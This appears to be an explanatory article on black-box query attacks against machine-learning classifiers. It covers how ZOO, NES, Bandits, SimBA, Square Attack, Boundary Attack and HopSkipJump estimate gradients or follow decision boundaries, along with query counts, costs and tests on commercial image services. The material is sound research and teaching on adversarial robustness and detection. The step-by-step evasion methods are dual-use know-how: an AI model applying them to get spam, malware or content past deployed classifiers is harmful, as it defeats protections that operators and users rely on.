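# Query-based attacks on machine-learning models and the detection of query sequences

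## Classifiers, small perturbations and access by query

In a query-based attack on a machine-learning model, someone who cannot look inside the model sends it inputs and uses its answers to find an input on which it fails. The model, which might be a spam filter, a malware scanner or a service that labels photographs, usually runs on a company's servers. A *query* is one input together with the answer that the model returns. These searches tend to need many queries, all of which pass through the operator's system, so the operator has some chance of noticing a search while it is still running. Most published work concerns image classifiers, which are also the easiest case to define.

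### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for the brightness of each grey pixel or three for each coloured pixel. It then computes a score for every possible class. In most neural networks, a last step called softmax makes each score lie between 0 and 1 and all the scores add up to 1, which is why Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat them as probabilities. F(x) denotes the scores of an input x, and f(x) denotes its label, the class with the highest score.

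Suppose a picture scores 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. Its label is cat. If someone alters the pixels so that the dog score creeps up at the expense of the cat score, the label stays the same until the two are level, and then it flips. The *decision boundary* is the set of all inputs at which the top two scores tie in this way. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, turn the idea into a single number for an altered picture x′:

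S(x′) = (best score among the other classes) − (score of the original class)

For the cat picture, S is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50. A negative value means the label has not changed, zero means the picture is on the boundary, and a positive value means the attack has worked. The attacker wants to raise S above zero while changing the picture as little as possible.

### How small is small

An *adversarial example* is an input x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Here x is the original input, d is a chosen distance, and ε is the *perturbation limit*, the largest change that still counts as small. The assumption is that a change within this limit does not alter the true class, so a new label must be a mistake.

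Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ on whether the model must classify x correctly before the attack. This affects the results. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and the pictures it already misclassifies are included, 20% of the pictures count as successes before the attack changes anything.

Two distances dominate the literature. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the list, and the L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. Take a grey picture of four pixels with the values 0.50, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.40, and alter it in two ways:

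- Shift every pixel by 0.03, up or down. The L∞ distance is 0.03. The L2 distance is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06.
- Shift the first pixel by 0.06 and leave the rest alone. Both distances are 0.06.

An L2 limit of 0.06 allows both pictures, while an L∞ limit of 0.05 allows only the one with the faint change everywhere. The two distances differ much more on real pictures. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers, and changing each of them by 0.05 gives an L∞ distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of about 26. A perturbation limit therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which distance it uses.

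The changes can be very slight. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a large image classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer could see. They also concede that no distance measure of this type captures what people perceive as similar. These measures fit even less well outside images. A malware author does not care how many bytes change, as long as the program still does its damage and gets past the detector. Carlini and colleagues still defend the standard limits, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions, although a model that passes may fail there too. That is a good reason to use such limits for testing, but they give little idea of what a real attacker can do, since many attackers do not need the change to be invisible.

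### What the attacker sees, wants and can spend

An attacker with *full access* has the model's structure and weights. The attacker can use them to compute the gradient, which describes how each score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and follow it towards the boundary. An attacker with *score access* sees only the model's confidence in each class, and one with *label-only access* sees only the winning class. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker sends no queries and instead makes the adversarial example on another model, perhaps a *substitute model* that imitates the target, hoping that the target will make the same mistake.

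Terms for model access vary. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines query access as the ability to submit inputs and receive labels or confidences, as a customer of a cloud service does. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists up to four levels, from "white-box" (full access) through "grey-box" and "black-box" to "no-box" (no direct access). Both schemes group score access with label-only access, although these two kinds of access differ greatly.

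In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked one ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) with an L∞ limit of 0.05, each time trying to force a randomly chosen wrong class. They varied how much of the classifier's answer the attack received. The last two columns of the table are calculated from a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries, which Ilyas and colleagues cite for one commercial image service, and a limit of 1,800 requests a minute, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright cite for another.

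| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at that price | Time at that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 6 minutes |
| Top label with its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |

Hiding the scores made the attack more than 200 times as expensive but did not stop it. The label-only row is based on 100 pictures, while the others are based on 1,000. It is also the most out of date. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks usually need up to tens of thousands of queries. At these prices, cost alone will not deter anyone with a serious motive.

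Real services often don't fit any row of the table exactly. When Ilyas and colleagues wrote, Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and the scores did not add up to 1. Photo-tagging apps list labels with no scores at all. Researchers give different reasons for studying label-only or score access, and these reasons do not really conflict. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argue for studying label-only access because deployed systems rarely expose scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) concentrates on score access because attacks with scores are generally stronger and harder to defend against.

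Attackers also differ in which errors they want. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a *targeted* attack must produce one particular class, which is harder because most wrong classes don't count as success. The distinction disappears for a malware detector because there are only two classes and the attacker only wants malicious files to be classified as benign.

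*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes query attackers as limited by a query budget and by how finely the answers are graded. Attackers may also be limited by the number of accounts they can open. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) consider a service that requires every user to open an account, for instance by linking a credit card or a phone number. The operator runs a *stateful detector*, a monitor that stores earlier queries and uses them to assess each new one, and closes an account when the monitor detects an attack. The attacker therefore loses one account for each detection before the attack succeeds. For an operator, the number of accounts lost is a more useful measure than the number of queries, because the operator can make accounts expensive without charging honest customers more for every query.

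### The loop that all query attacks share

In every query attack, the attacker repeatedly chooses an input, reads the answer, and revises an estimate of where the boundary lies to choose the next input. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes this cycle for attacks with score access. The attack tracks the margin by which the original class leads the highest-scoring other class (the quantity S with its sign reversed), tries new pictures within the perturbation limit, and stops when the margin turns negative or the query budget runs out.

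An attacker can find where a model's label changes with far fewer queries by using each answer to choose the next query. Suppose an attacker who sees only the model's labels blends a photograph labelled cat with one labelled dog. The label is cat at 0% dog and dog at 100%, so it must change somewhere in between. The attacker first queries the 50% blend, then the 75% blend if the answer is still cat or the 25% blend if it is dog. Each answer halves the range in which the change must lie, so ten queries locate it to within about a tenth of a percentage point (1/1,024 of the range). An attacker who had to choose every query in advance would need 1,023 evenly spaced blends for the same precision, about a hundred times as many. According to *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, most query-based attacks begin with a binary search of this sort.

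Finding the boundary along one line is easier than finding its nearest point, which probably lies in one of the hundreds of thousands of other directions in which an image can change. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues searches for a nearer point by trial and error. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, however different from the original, and proposes a small random step that brings it slightly closer to the original. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes the step; otherwise it tries another. Each query therefore depends on all the earlier answers. An attacker with score access learns more from each round, because comparing the scores of nearby inputs gives an estimate of the gradient.

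A query in an attack does not always depend on the answer to the one before. A single round may take several queries, and HopSkipJumpAttack sends most of its queries in batches, adapting between batches rather than within them. Whether or not the queries are batched, a search made of small steps and local samples produces inputs that lie close together, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner built their detector on that regularity.

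### From spam filters to remote image classifiers

Probing a classifier through its answers predates modern neural networks. At a spam conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning program could beat another, a spam filter, by finding which words to add to a message to get it through. Spammers needed to see the filter's verdict, and they could do so with tracking pixels, which are tiny images unique to each message. When the recipient opens the message, their mail program fetches the image from the sender's server, which shows the sender which variants reached an inbox. According to the online outlet 150sec, this feedback cut the number of added words from hundreds to fewer than thirty.

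The theory followed in 2005, when Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the earlier assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can ask for the label of any other. The attacker must find a message that passes and whose distance from the message they would ideally send is within a fixed factor of the smallest possible. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Lowd and Meek gave efficient algorithms for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word or feature and therefore have a flat boundary, and tested them on real spam data. Modern query-based attacks address essentially the same problem at a larger scale, trying to change a label with a small perturbation and few queries.

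Those algorithms did not carry over to deep networks, whose boundaries curve. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the first attacks on commercial image and data classifiers over the network trained substitute models and transferred the results. Brendel and colleagues then ran the Boundary Attack directly on two Clarifai models, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, using only the final decision. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision without a full list of its classes. They started from a photograph of a dog and worked towards a photograph of skiers, ending with an image that looked like the skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The attack required an L∞ limit of 0.1, twice the limit they used on their own classifier. The result is a single demonstration image, with no success rate for the service.

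### The same searches as a test

Developers and auditors run these attacks too. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that attacks needing only query access are suited to evaluating machine-learning services in real use, where an outside tester has no more access than a customer. It also notes that known methods of this type do not guarantee success. If a search uses up its query budget without finding an adversarial example, one may still exist within the perturbation limit.

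Query attacks are useful even to testers who own the model. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to try at least one attack that works without gradients and at least one that uses only labels. These attacks can help reveal gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. An attack with full access has more information than a query attack, so it should do better on nearly every picture. If it does worse, the defence is probably masking the gradients. This check is less reliable for models that add randomness to their answers. Carlini and colleagues warned that even the best gradient-free attacks in 2019 did poorly against such models, so a failed attack was weak evidence that the defence was sound.

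## Estimating a gradient from confidence scores

An attacker with score access learns from a query even when the label does not change. If brightening one pixel lowers the cat score from 0.700 to 0.699, the label is still "cat", but the attacker now knows which way to move that pixel. With enough such measurements, the attacker can approximate the gradient that someone with full access would compute from the weights.

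The attacker first turns the scores into a single number, the *loss* L, which rises as the picture gets closer to causing the desired mistake. For an untargeted attack, L can be the quantity S defined earlier. For a targeted attack, it can be the score of the target class. Some papers flip the sign and minimize L instead, but the search is the same.

### One number at a time

The simplest measurement changes one of the numbers that make up the picture and leaves the rest alone. The attacker raises number i by a small amount h and queries the model, then lowers it by h and queries again. The slope is the difference between the two losses divided by the distance between the two points:

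slope for number i ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ changes number i by 1 and leaves every other number unchanged. If L is −0.498 after raising a pixel by 0.01 and −0.502 after lowering it by 0.01, the slope is 0.004 / 0.02 = 0.2, so the attacker should brighten that pixel.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this formula to build an attack in *ZOO*, short for zeroth order optimisation, which uses the values of a function but not its derivatives. At two queries for each of the 268,203 numbers in a 299-by-299 colour picture, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. At the price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries used earlier, a single gradient would cost about $1,290.

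ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient at each step. It picks 128 numbers at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, and changes only those numbers. It also searches a smaller space by designing a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it to cover the picture, which leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust instead of 268,203. If the coarse perturbation isn't enough, the attack moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels, and concentrates on the regions it has already changed most, which tend to lie near the main object.

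Chen and colleagues tried the full set of techniques on a deliberately hard picture, a bagel for which the coarse search had failed to produce any wrong label. They aimed for "grand piano", a class to which the network initially gave 0.0006% confidence. The attack first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement of the search space, it did not succeed within 20,000 steps.

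### Many numbers at once

An attacker can also change every number in the picture at the same time, in a random direction, and measure the slope along that direction. Ilyas and colleagues did this in 2018 with an existing optimisation method called natural evolution strategies, or NES. Each direction u is a list of random numbers, one for every number in the picture, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker queries x + σu, where σ (sigma) sets how far the query lies from the current picture, and estimates the gradient as

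ĝ = average of L(x + σu)·u / σ

To see why this works, let g be the true gradient. Near x, the loss L(x + σu) is roughly L(x) + σ(g·u), where g·u is the slope in the direction u. Multiplying by u and dividing by σ gives two terms, L(x)u/σ and (g·u)u. The first contains no information about the slope, and it cancels if the attacker also queries the opposite direction, −u, as Ilyas and colleagues do. The second averages to g, because the entries of u are independent and their squares average 1.

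A picture with only two numbers, a and b, makes this concrete. Suppose the loss is L = 3a − b, the current picture is at the origin, and σ is 0.1. The true gradient is (3, −1), although the attacker doesn't know it. The attacker tries the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with both signs:

| Point queried | Loss | Loss × direction / σ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | (2, 2) |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 | (2, 2) |
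| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | (4, −4) |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.4 | (4, −4) |

The slope along (1, 1) is (0.2 + 0.2) / 0.2 = 2, and the slope along (1, −1) is (0.4 + 0.4) / 0.2 = 4. The average of the last column is (3, −1), which is exactly the gradient and took four queries to compute.

The attacker then moves the picture. For an L∞ limit, the rule is

new x = clip(x + η·sign(ĝ))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every number moves by the same amount η. The clip function pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value or out of the range from 0 to 1. In the example, sign(3, −1) is (1, −1). If η is 0.01, the first step raises a by 0.01, lowers b by 0.01 and adds 0.04 to the loss. With ε = 0.05, both numbers reach the limit after five such steps. The example ignores the lower limit of 0 on pixel values. Discarding the size of the slopes makes sense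 here because the L∞ limit applies to each number separately, so a number with a gentle slope can move as far as one with a steep slope without increasing the L∞ distance.

### Why real pictures need far more queries

The estimate in the example was exact because the loss was a straight-line function, the answers contained no noise, and there were as many perpendicular directions as numbers in the input. Covering every direction of a 299-by-299 colour picture would again take 536,406 queries. Ilyas and colleagues instead used 50 queries for each estimate. Even 50 separate random directions would capture, on average, less than one five-thousandth of the gradient's squared length, so such an estimate is almost entirely error.

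The gradient estimate is still useful because its errors point in different directions from one batch to the next and partly cancel, while its small correct component keeps pointing the same way. The targeted attack needed a median of 11,550 queries, or roughly 230 steps of 50 queries each. That is about 2% of the queries finite differences would need for a single full gradient.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how much gradient error an attack can tolerate. They took the true gradient of an ImageNet classifier, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of its components, and gave the rest random signs. One step of size 0.05 using this damaged gradient made the classifier fail on more than 60% of 1,000 images. Fifty queries give a much worse estimate, but NES compensates by taking hundreds of steps.

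### Choosing the distance between queries

Choosing σ involves a compromise between bias and sensitivity to noise. If σ is large, the queries lie far from the current picture, and the loss may curve between them, making the measured slope differ from the slope at the picture itself. Averaging more queries does not remove this bias. If σ is very small, the losses barely differ between queries, and noise or rounding in the scores can hide the difference.

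Suppose the loss along one direction is 3a + 20a³, so that the true slope at a = 0 is 3, and suppose rounding shifts each reported loss by up to 0.005. The two-sided measurement then has a bias of 20σ² and a rounding error of up to 0.005/σ:

| σ | Bias | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 5 |

The best distance here is 0.05. At 0.001 the bias is almost zero, but the rounding error can exceed the slope, so the attacker may not even learn the slope's sign. Chen and colleagues used a distance of 0.0001 in ZOO, and Ilyas and colleagues used a σ of 0.001 in NES. Such small distances work well on a research model that returns scores with many decimal places, but much less well on a service that rounds its scores. An operator can make the attack harder still by adding noise to the scores.

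### Reusing gradients and shrinking the search

*Prior Convictions* proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Any large reduction in queries therefore has to come from prior knowledge, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry found two useful kinds. First, successive gradients in an attack are similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically about 0.9. NES doesn't use this similarity and starts every estimate from scratch. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so an attacker can treat a tile of 10 by 10 pixels as a single unit, which reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of 100.

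The Bandits attack, named after a branch of optimisation theory, keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In each round it makes two versions of the estimate, one shifted slightly in a random direction and the other in the opposite direction, and tests each with one query. It moves the estimate towards the version that raises the loss more, then changes the image in the direction of the updated estimate. A round takes only two queries because most of the information comes from earlier rounds.

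The paper compared the attacks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with a cap of 10,000 queries each. Under an L∞ limit, NES failed on 22.2% of the pictures and used 1,735 queries on average when it succeeded. With the running guess alone, failures fell to 11.6%, but the average rose slightly to 1,781. The average rose only because it included harder pictures on which NES had failed. On the pictures where NES had succeeded, the running guess needed 1,214 queries on average. Adding tiles cut failures to 4.6% and the average on those same pictures to 703. In places, the paper's text claims somewhat larger gains than its table supports. The table shows about 2.5 times fewer queries than NES under the L∞ limit and 2.9 times fewer under the L2 limit.

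Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) dropped gradient estimation in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack, SimBA, picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions and adds a small step along it to the input. If the score of the correct class falls, the attack keeps the step. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't lower the score either, it discards the direction. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

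SimBA never uses a direction twice, so no step can cancel another. By Pythagoras, T accepted steps of length s produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of s√T. With the step length of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 accepted steps produce a norm of 4.

The choice of directions matters more than the rest of the method. In the simplest version, each direction is one colour of one pixel. SimBA can instead use smooth wave patterns spread across the picture, starting with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. On one network, 98% of the wave patterns lowered the correct label's score when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions. But because it searches a smaller space, the wave version failed on about 2.5% of pictures in targeted attacks, even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version eventually succeeded on all of them.

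*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes a set of search directions built from the main patterns in the gradients of image classifiers. This set clearly beat single pixels but only roughly matched a well-tuned set of waves, which suggests that waves are already close to the limit for a search through one fixed set. SimBA remains a common point of comparison, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it a strong baseline.

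### Random squares

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name and published at a conference in 2020, also works without a gradient. Its version for L∞ limits starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by either +ε or −ε. It then repeats a short loop:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
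2. Set each colour throughout the square to its original value plus ε or minus ε, choosing the sign at random.
3. Query the model, and keep the change only if the loss has risen.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a 299-by-299 picture, the first ones are 67 pixels wide and cover 5% of the area, and the attack halves that area after 10 steps, again after 50, and so on. Except in pixels that are already nearly black or white, the attack keeps every pixel value at the perturbation limit throughout, whereas NES takes several steps to reach that limit.

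The squares suit most image networks, which are convolutional and slide small filters over the picture. A change affects a filter most when it fills the filter's whole window. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels, a square of 6 by 6 contains 16 complete windows. A strip of 3 by 12 changes the same number of pixels but contains only 10, and a strip of 2 by 18 contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on the network ResNet-50, where the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with scattered pixels.

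Square Attack checks only whether the new loss is higher than the best one so far, while NES uses the size of the difference. Square Attack still depends on scores, because the loss changes long before the label does, and an attacker who sees only labels can't compare losses directly.

Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it also works on models whose gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network trained to resist L∞ perturbations, using an L2 limit of 2.5. A standard gradient attack with full access to the network left its accuracy at 36.0%, even after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. SimBA, which also avoids gradients, left it at 75.8%, so avoiding gradients does not by itself make an attack effective on such a network.

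### The original experiments compared

The results below are all for ImageNet classifiers. The attacks were untargeted except in the first NES test. The ZOO query count is the maximum its 1,500 steps allowed, counting two queries for each slope measured.

| Attack | Reported by | Network and pictures | Change to the picture | Success rate | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Chen and colleagues | Inception-v3, 150 | average L2 of 1.2 | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
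| NES, targeted | Ilyas and colleagues | Inception-v3, 1,000 | L∞ up to 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| NES, untargeted | Ilyas and colleagues, *Prior Convictions* | Inception-v3, 10,000 | fixed L∞ limit | 77.8% | 1,735 (average) |
| Bandits | Ilyas and colleagues, *Prior Convictions* | Inception-v3, 10,000 | fixed L∞ limit | 95.4% | 1,117 (average) |
| SimBA, pixels | Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50, 1,000 | average L2 of 4.0 | 98.6% | 1,665 (average) |
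| SimBA, waves | Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50, 1,000 | average L2 of 3.1 | 97.8% | 1,283 (average) |
| Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | Inception-v3, 1,000 | L∞ up to 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 (average) |

Much of the table's almost 2,000-fold drop in queries over two years comes from a change in the task. ZOO tried to minimize the L2 distance and averaged 1.2. Square Attack had an L∞ limit of 0.05, which allows an L2 distance of about 26 on images of this size, more than 20 times as large.

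Tests that use the same pictures and limits measure progress better. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Bandits and Square Attack on three networks with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. Bandits averaged 957, 727 and 394 queries, while Square Attack averaged 197, 73 and 31 and failed less often. On the third network, VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, because in at least half of the successful attacks the random stripes fooled the classifier before any search began. Square Attack's advantage was smaller under an L2 limit of 5. On pictures for which every attack fooled ResNet-50, it averaged 287 queries, about half the 563 that the wave version of SimBA needed.

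SimBA's success rate also depends heavily on whether the size of the perturbation is limited. Guo and colleagues let the perturbation grow until the attack worked and reported its average size. When Andriushchenko and colleagues imposed the L2 limit of 5, the wave version failed on 12.7% of pictures on ResNet-50 and 35.5% on Inception-v3. They attribute SimBA's inefficiency partly to its perpendicular steps, which prevent it from undoing a poor step later.

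### Tests on commercial services

Ilyas and colleagues started their attack on Google Cloud Vision from a picture of a dog. The service did not list "dog" among its labels for the photograph of skiers, so starting from that photograph would have given them no score to raise. Their method moves the dog picture closer to the photograph of skiers in stages, keeping "dog" on the list throughout, and uses NES to raise the "dog" score again between stages.

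They gave no query count for this demonstration, but *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) dates it to December 2017 and estimates that it took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries for one picture. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Guo and colleagues quote for the service, those queries would have cost about $30.

Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on the same service with 50 random pictures. They counted an attack as successful if it removed all of the service's original top three labels, and at each step SimBA tried to lower the highest remaining score among those three. It succeeded on about 70% of the pictures within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 per picture, while a label-only attack with the same budget succeeded on 25%. In one example, the service's top labels for a picture of camera equipment after the attack were "weapon" and "gun".

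Fifty pictures give a far better estimate of a success rate than one does, but the two tests had different aims. Removing three labels is easier than forcing a particular wrong one, especially when the service can choose among thousands of labels, many of them near-synonyms. Both tests used the service as it was in 2019 or earlier.

### Figures from 2026

*Dashed Line Defense* reports more recent results for research models. It tested Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, all of which the undefended classifiers had labelled correctly. The L∞ limit was again 0.05, but the cap was only 2,500 queries. The attack succeeded on 98.4% of the pictures against WideResNet-50, 96.9% against RegNet-Y and 84.9% against MaxViT-T. The experiments used only Square Attack, partly because the 2025 benchmark BlackboxBench ranks it as the strongest attack with score access. Bandits had been too weak in preliminary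 tests to give meaningful results.

These success rates are comparable with those from 2019 in distance and goal, but not in query cap. No average query count is available to compare with the older ones, but 2,500 queries were enough for most pictures. At the prices and request limits used earlier, 2,500 queries would cost $6 and take less than a minute and a half. The attack succeeded less often on MaxViT-T than on the other two networks, perhaps because MaxViT-T combines convolution with another mechanism, attention, to which the argument about filters and squares does not apply in the same way. One network is too little evidence to tell, and a larger query budget might close the gap.

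## Following the decision boundary with labels alone

When a model returns only the winning class, almost any small change to a picture leaves the label as it was, so an attacker can't measure a slope or tell whether a step was in the right direction. A tiny change can flip the label only at the decision boundary. Attacks with label-only access therefore find the boundary first and then move along it, looking for the point closest to the original picture.

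### Bisection

The attacker needs the original picture and a second picture with a different label. The second picture can look like anything, but it is often random noise in an untargeted attack and is an ordinary photograph of the target class in a targeted one. Brendel and colleagues call the second picture "adversarial" even when the model labels it correctly, because its label is one the attacker wants. Likewise, a "wrong" label is wrong for the original picture but may be correct for the second.

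The label must change somewhere on the straight line between the two pictures, and the halving method described earlier finds that point quickly. If the pictures are an L2 distance of 10 apart, ten queries narrow the search to a stretch of 10/2¹⁰, just under 0.01. Extra precision takes few extra queries. HopSkipJumpAttack, explained below, uses 26 queries by default on a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which narrows the line to one part in 58 million.

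If the label changes several times along the line, bisection still finds one of the crossings, though not necessarily the one nearest the original. Even the nearest crossing on the line is usually far from the original. According to Brendel and colleagues, searching along a random line from the original produces plainly visible changes, orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. Most of the work is moving from that first crossing to a much closer one.

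### Boundary Attack

Starting from the second picture, the Boundary Attack does this by trial and error, in rounds of three steps:

1. Take a random step sideways. The attack draws a random change, scales it to a set fraction of the current distance from the original, and adjusts it so that the new picture is exactly as far from the original as the old one.
2. Take a short step straight towards the original.
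3. Query the result, and keep it only if the label is still wrong.

Suppose the current distance is 10 and the step in the second stage covers 1% of it. A successful round reduces the distance to 9.9. If each successful round cuts the remaining distance by 1%, getting from 10 to 1 would take 230 successful rounds, plus the failed ones.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half the sideways steps should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much over that length, and the attack shortens the sideways step. It also shortens the step towards the original when too many such steps fail, and it finishes when that step length is close to zero.

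On the network ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues needed an average of 1.2 million queries per picture to reach that point. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has full access to the model, used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradient computations. The perturbations were about equally small. The median squared change per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for the Boundary Attack and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's. An attacker who only wants a change that nobody notices can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the picture looked clearly like a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

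Brendel and colleagues also tested the attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that makes the gradients of the scores vanish. A simple gradient attack failed completely on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still worked. The squared size of its perturbations grew by about 17% on handwritten digits and more than doubled on small photographs. The commercial Clarifai models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise.

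### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, although a failure shows which side of the boundary that direction leads to. HopSkipJumpAttack, which Chen and colleagues (not the Chen behind ZOO) published in 2019, uses both successes and failures to estimate the boundary's *normal*, the direction perpendicular to the boundary that points into the region where the label is wrong. At the boundary, this is also the direction of the gradient of S.

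Each round starts with a bisection that puts the picture almost exactly on the boundary. The attack then queries B points around it, each a small distance δ away in a random direction u of length 1. It records the answer φ as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is the original label. The estimate is

ĝ = sum of (φ − φ̄)·u / (B − 1)

where φ̄ is the mean of the B answers. The attack steps in the direction of ĝ, halving the step until the picture has a wrong label, and then bisects back towards the original. The step itself may take the picture further away. The gain comes from the bisection, because the line from the new position to the original usually crosses the boundary at a closer point.

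The loss from the previous section, 3a − b, shows what the labels leave out. Treat it as the score S, so that the boundary is the line where 3a − b = 0, and suppose the current picture is at the origin. The true normal points along (3, −1). The attacker tries the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in both signs and sees only the third column of the table:

| Direction | Sign of 3a − b | Answer φ | φ × direction |
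|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | positive, slope 2 | +1 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | negative, slope −2 | −1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | positive, slope 4 | +1 | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | negative, slope −4 | −1 | (1, −1) |

The mean answer is 0 and the last column adds up to (4, 0). Dividing by B − 1 = 3 gives (4/3, 0), which the attack rescales to (1, 0) because it uses only the direction. The angle between (1, 0) and the true normal is about 18 degrees. With scores, the same four directions gave the gradient exactly, because the scores showed that the slope along (1, −1) was twice the slope along (1, 1). Labels don't show these magnitudes, so both directions count equally.

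Trying more directions recovers some of the lost information. If the attacker also tries (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives, and scales every direction to length 1, the estimate points along (2.41, −1) and is only 4 degrees off. If the original picture is at (−10, 0) and we ignore the limits on pixel values, the current distance is 10, and the nearest point on the boundary is (−1, −3), at a distance of 9.49. A step along (1, 0) leads straight away from the original, and the bisection returns the picture to where it started. But a step of length 10 along the better estimate, followed by a bisection, reduces the distance to 9.56.

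Subtracting the mean answer helps when the answers are mostly the same. Bisection always stops slightly on the wrong-label side of the boundary, so more than half of the queries may return a wrong label. If 95 of 100 answers are +1, the mean is 0.9. After the subtraction, each +1 counts as 0.1 and each −1 counts as −1.9, so the five rare answers together carry as much weight as the 95 common ones. Without the subtraction, the common answers would mostly contribute a sum of random directions. Chen and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the noise once the expected answer differs from zero by more than roughly 1/√B, where B is the number of queries. For 100 queries, this threshold is about 0.1.

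They compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original after a given number of queries:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

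HopSkipJump found adversarial examples closer to the original inputs in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. Targeted attacks still needed many queries, and on ImageNet the targeted version of HopSkipJump had not matched attacks with full access to the model after 25,000 queries.

HopSkipJump had little success against a digit classifier that had gone through *adversarial training*, training on adversarial examples so that the model learns to resist them. With an L∞ limit of 0.3 and 50,000 queries, it succeeded on 11.0% of the pictures. A standard gradient attack with full access to the model succeeded on 7.4%. Hiding the gradients would not have protected the classifier any better, so its resistance evidently came from its training.

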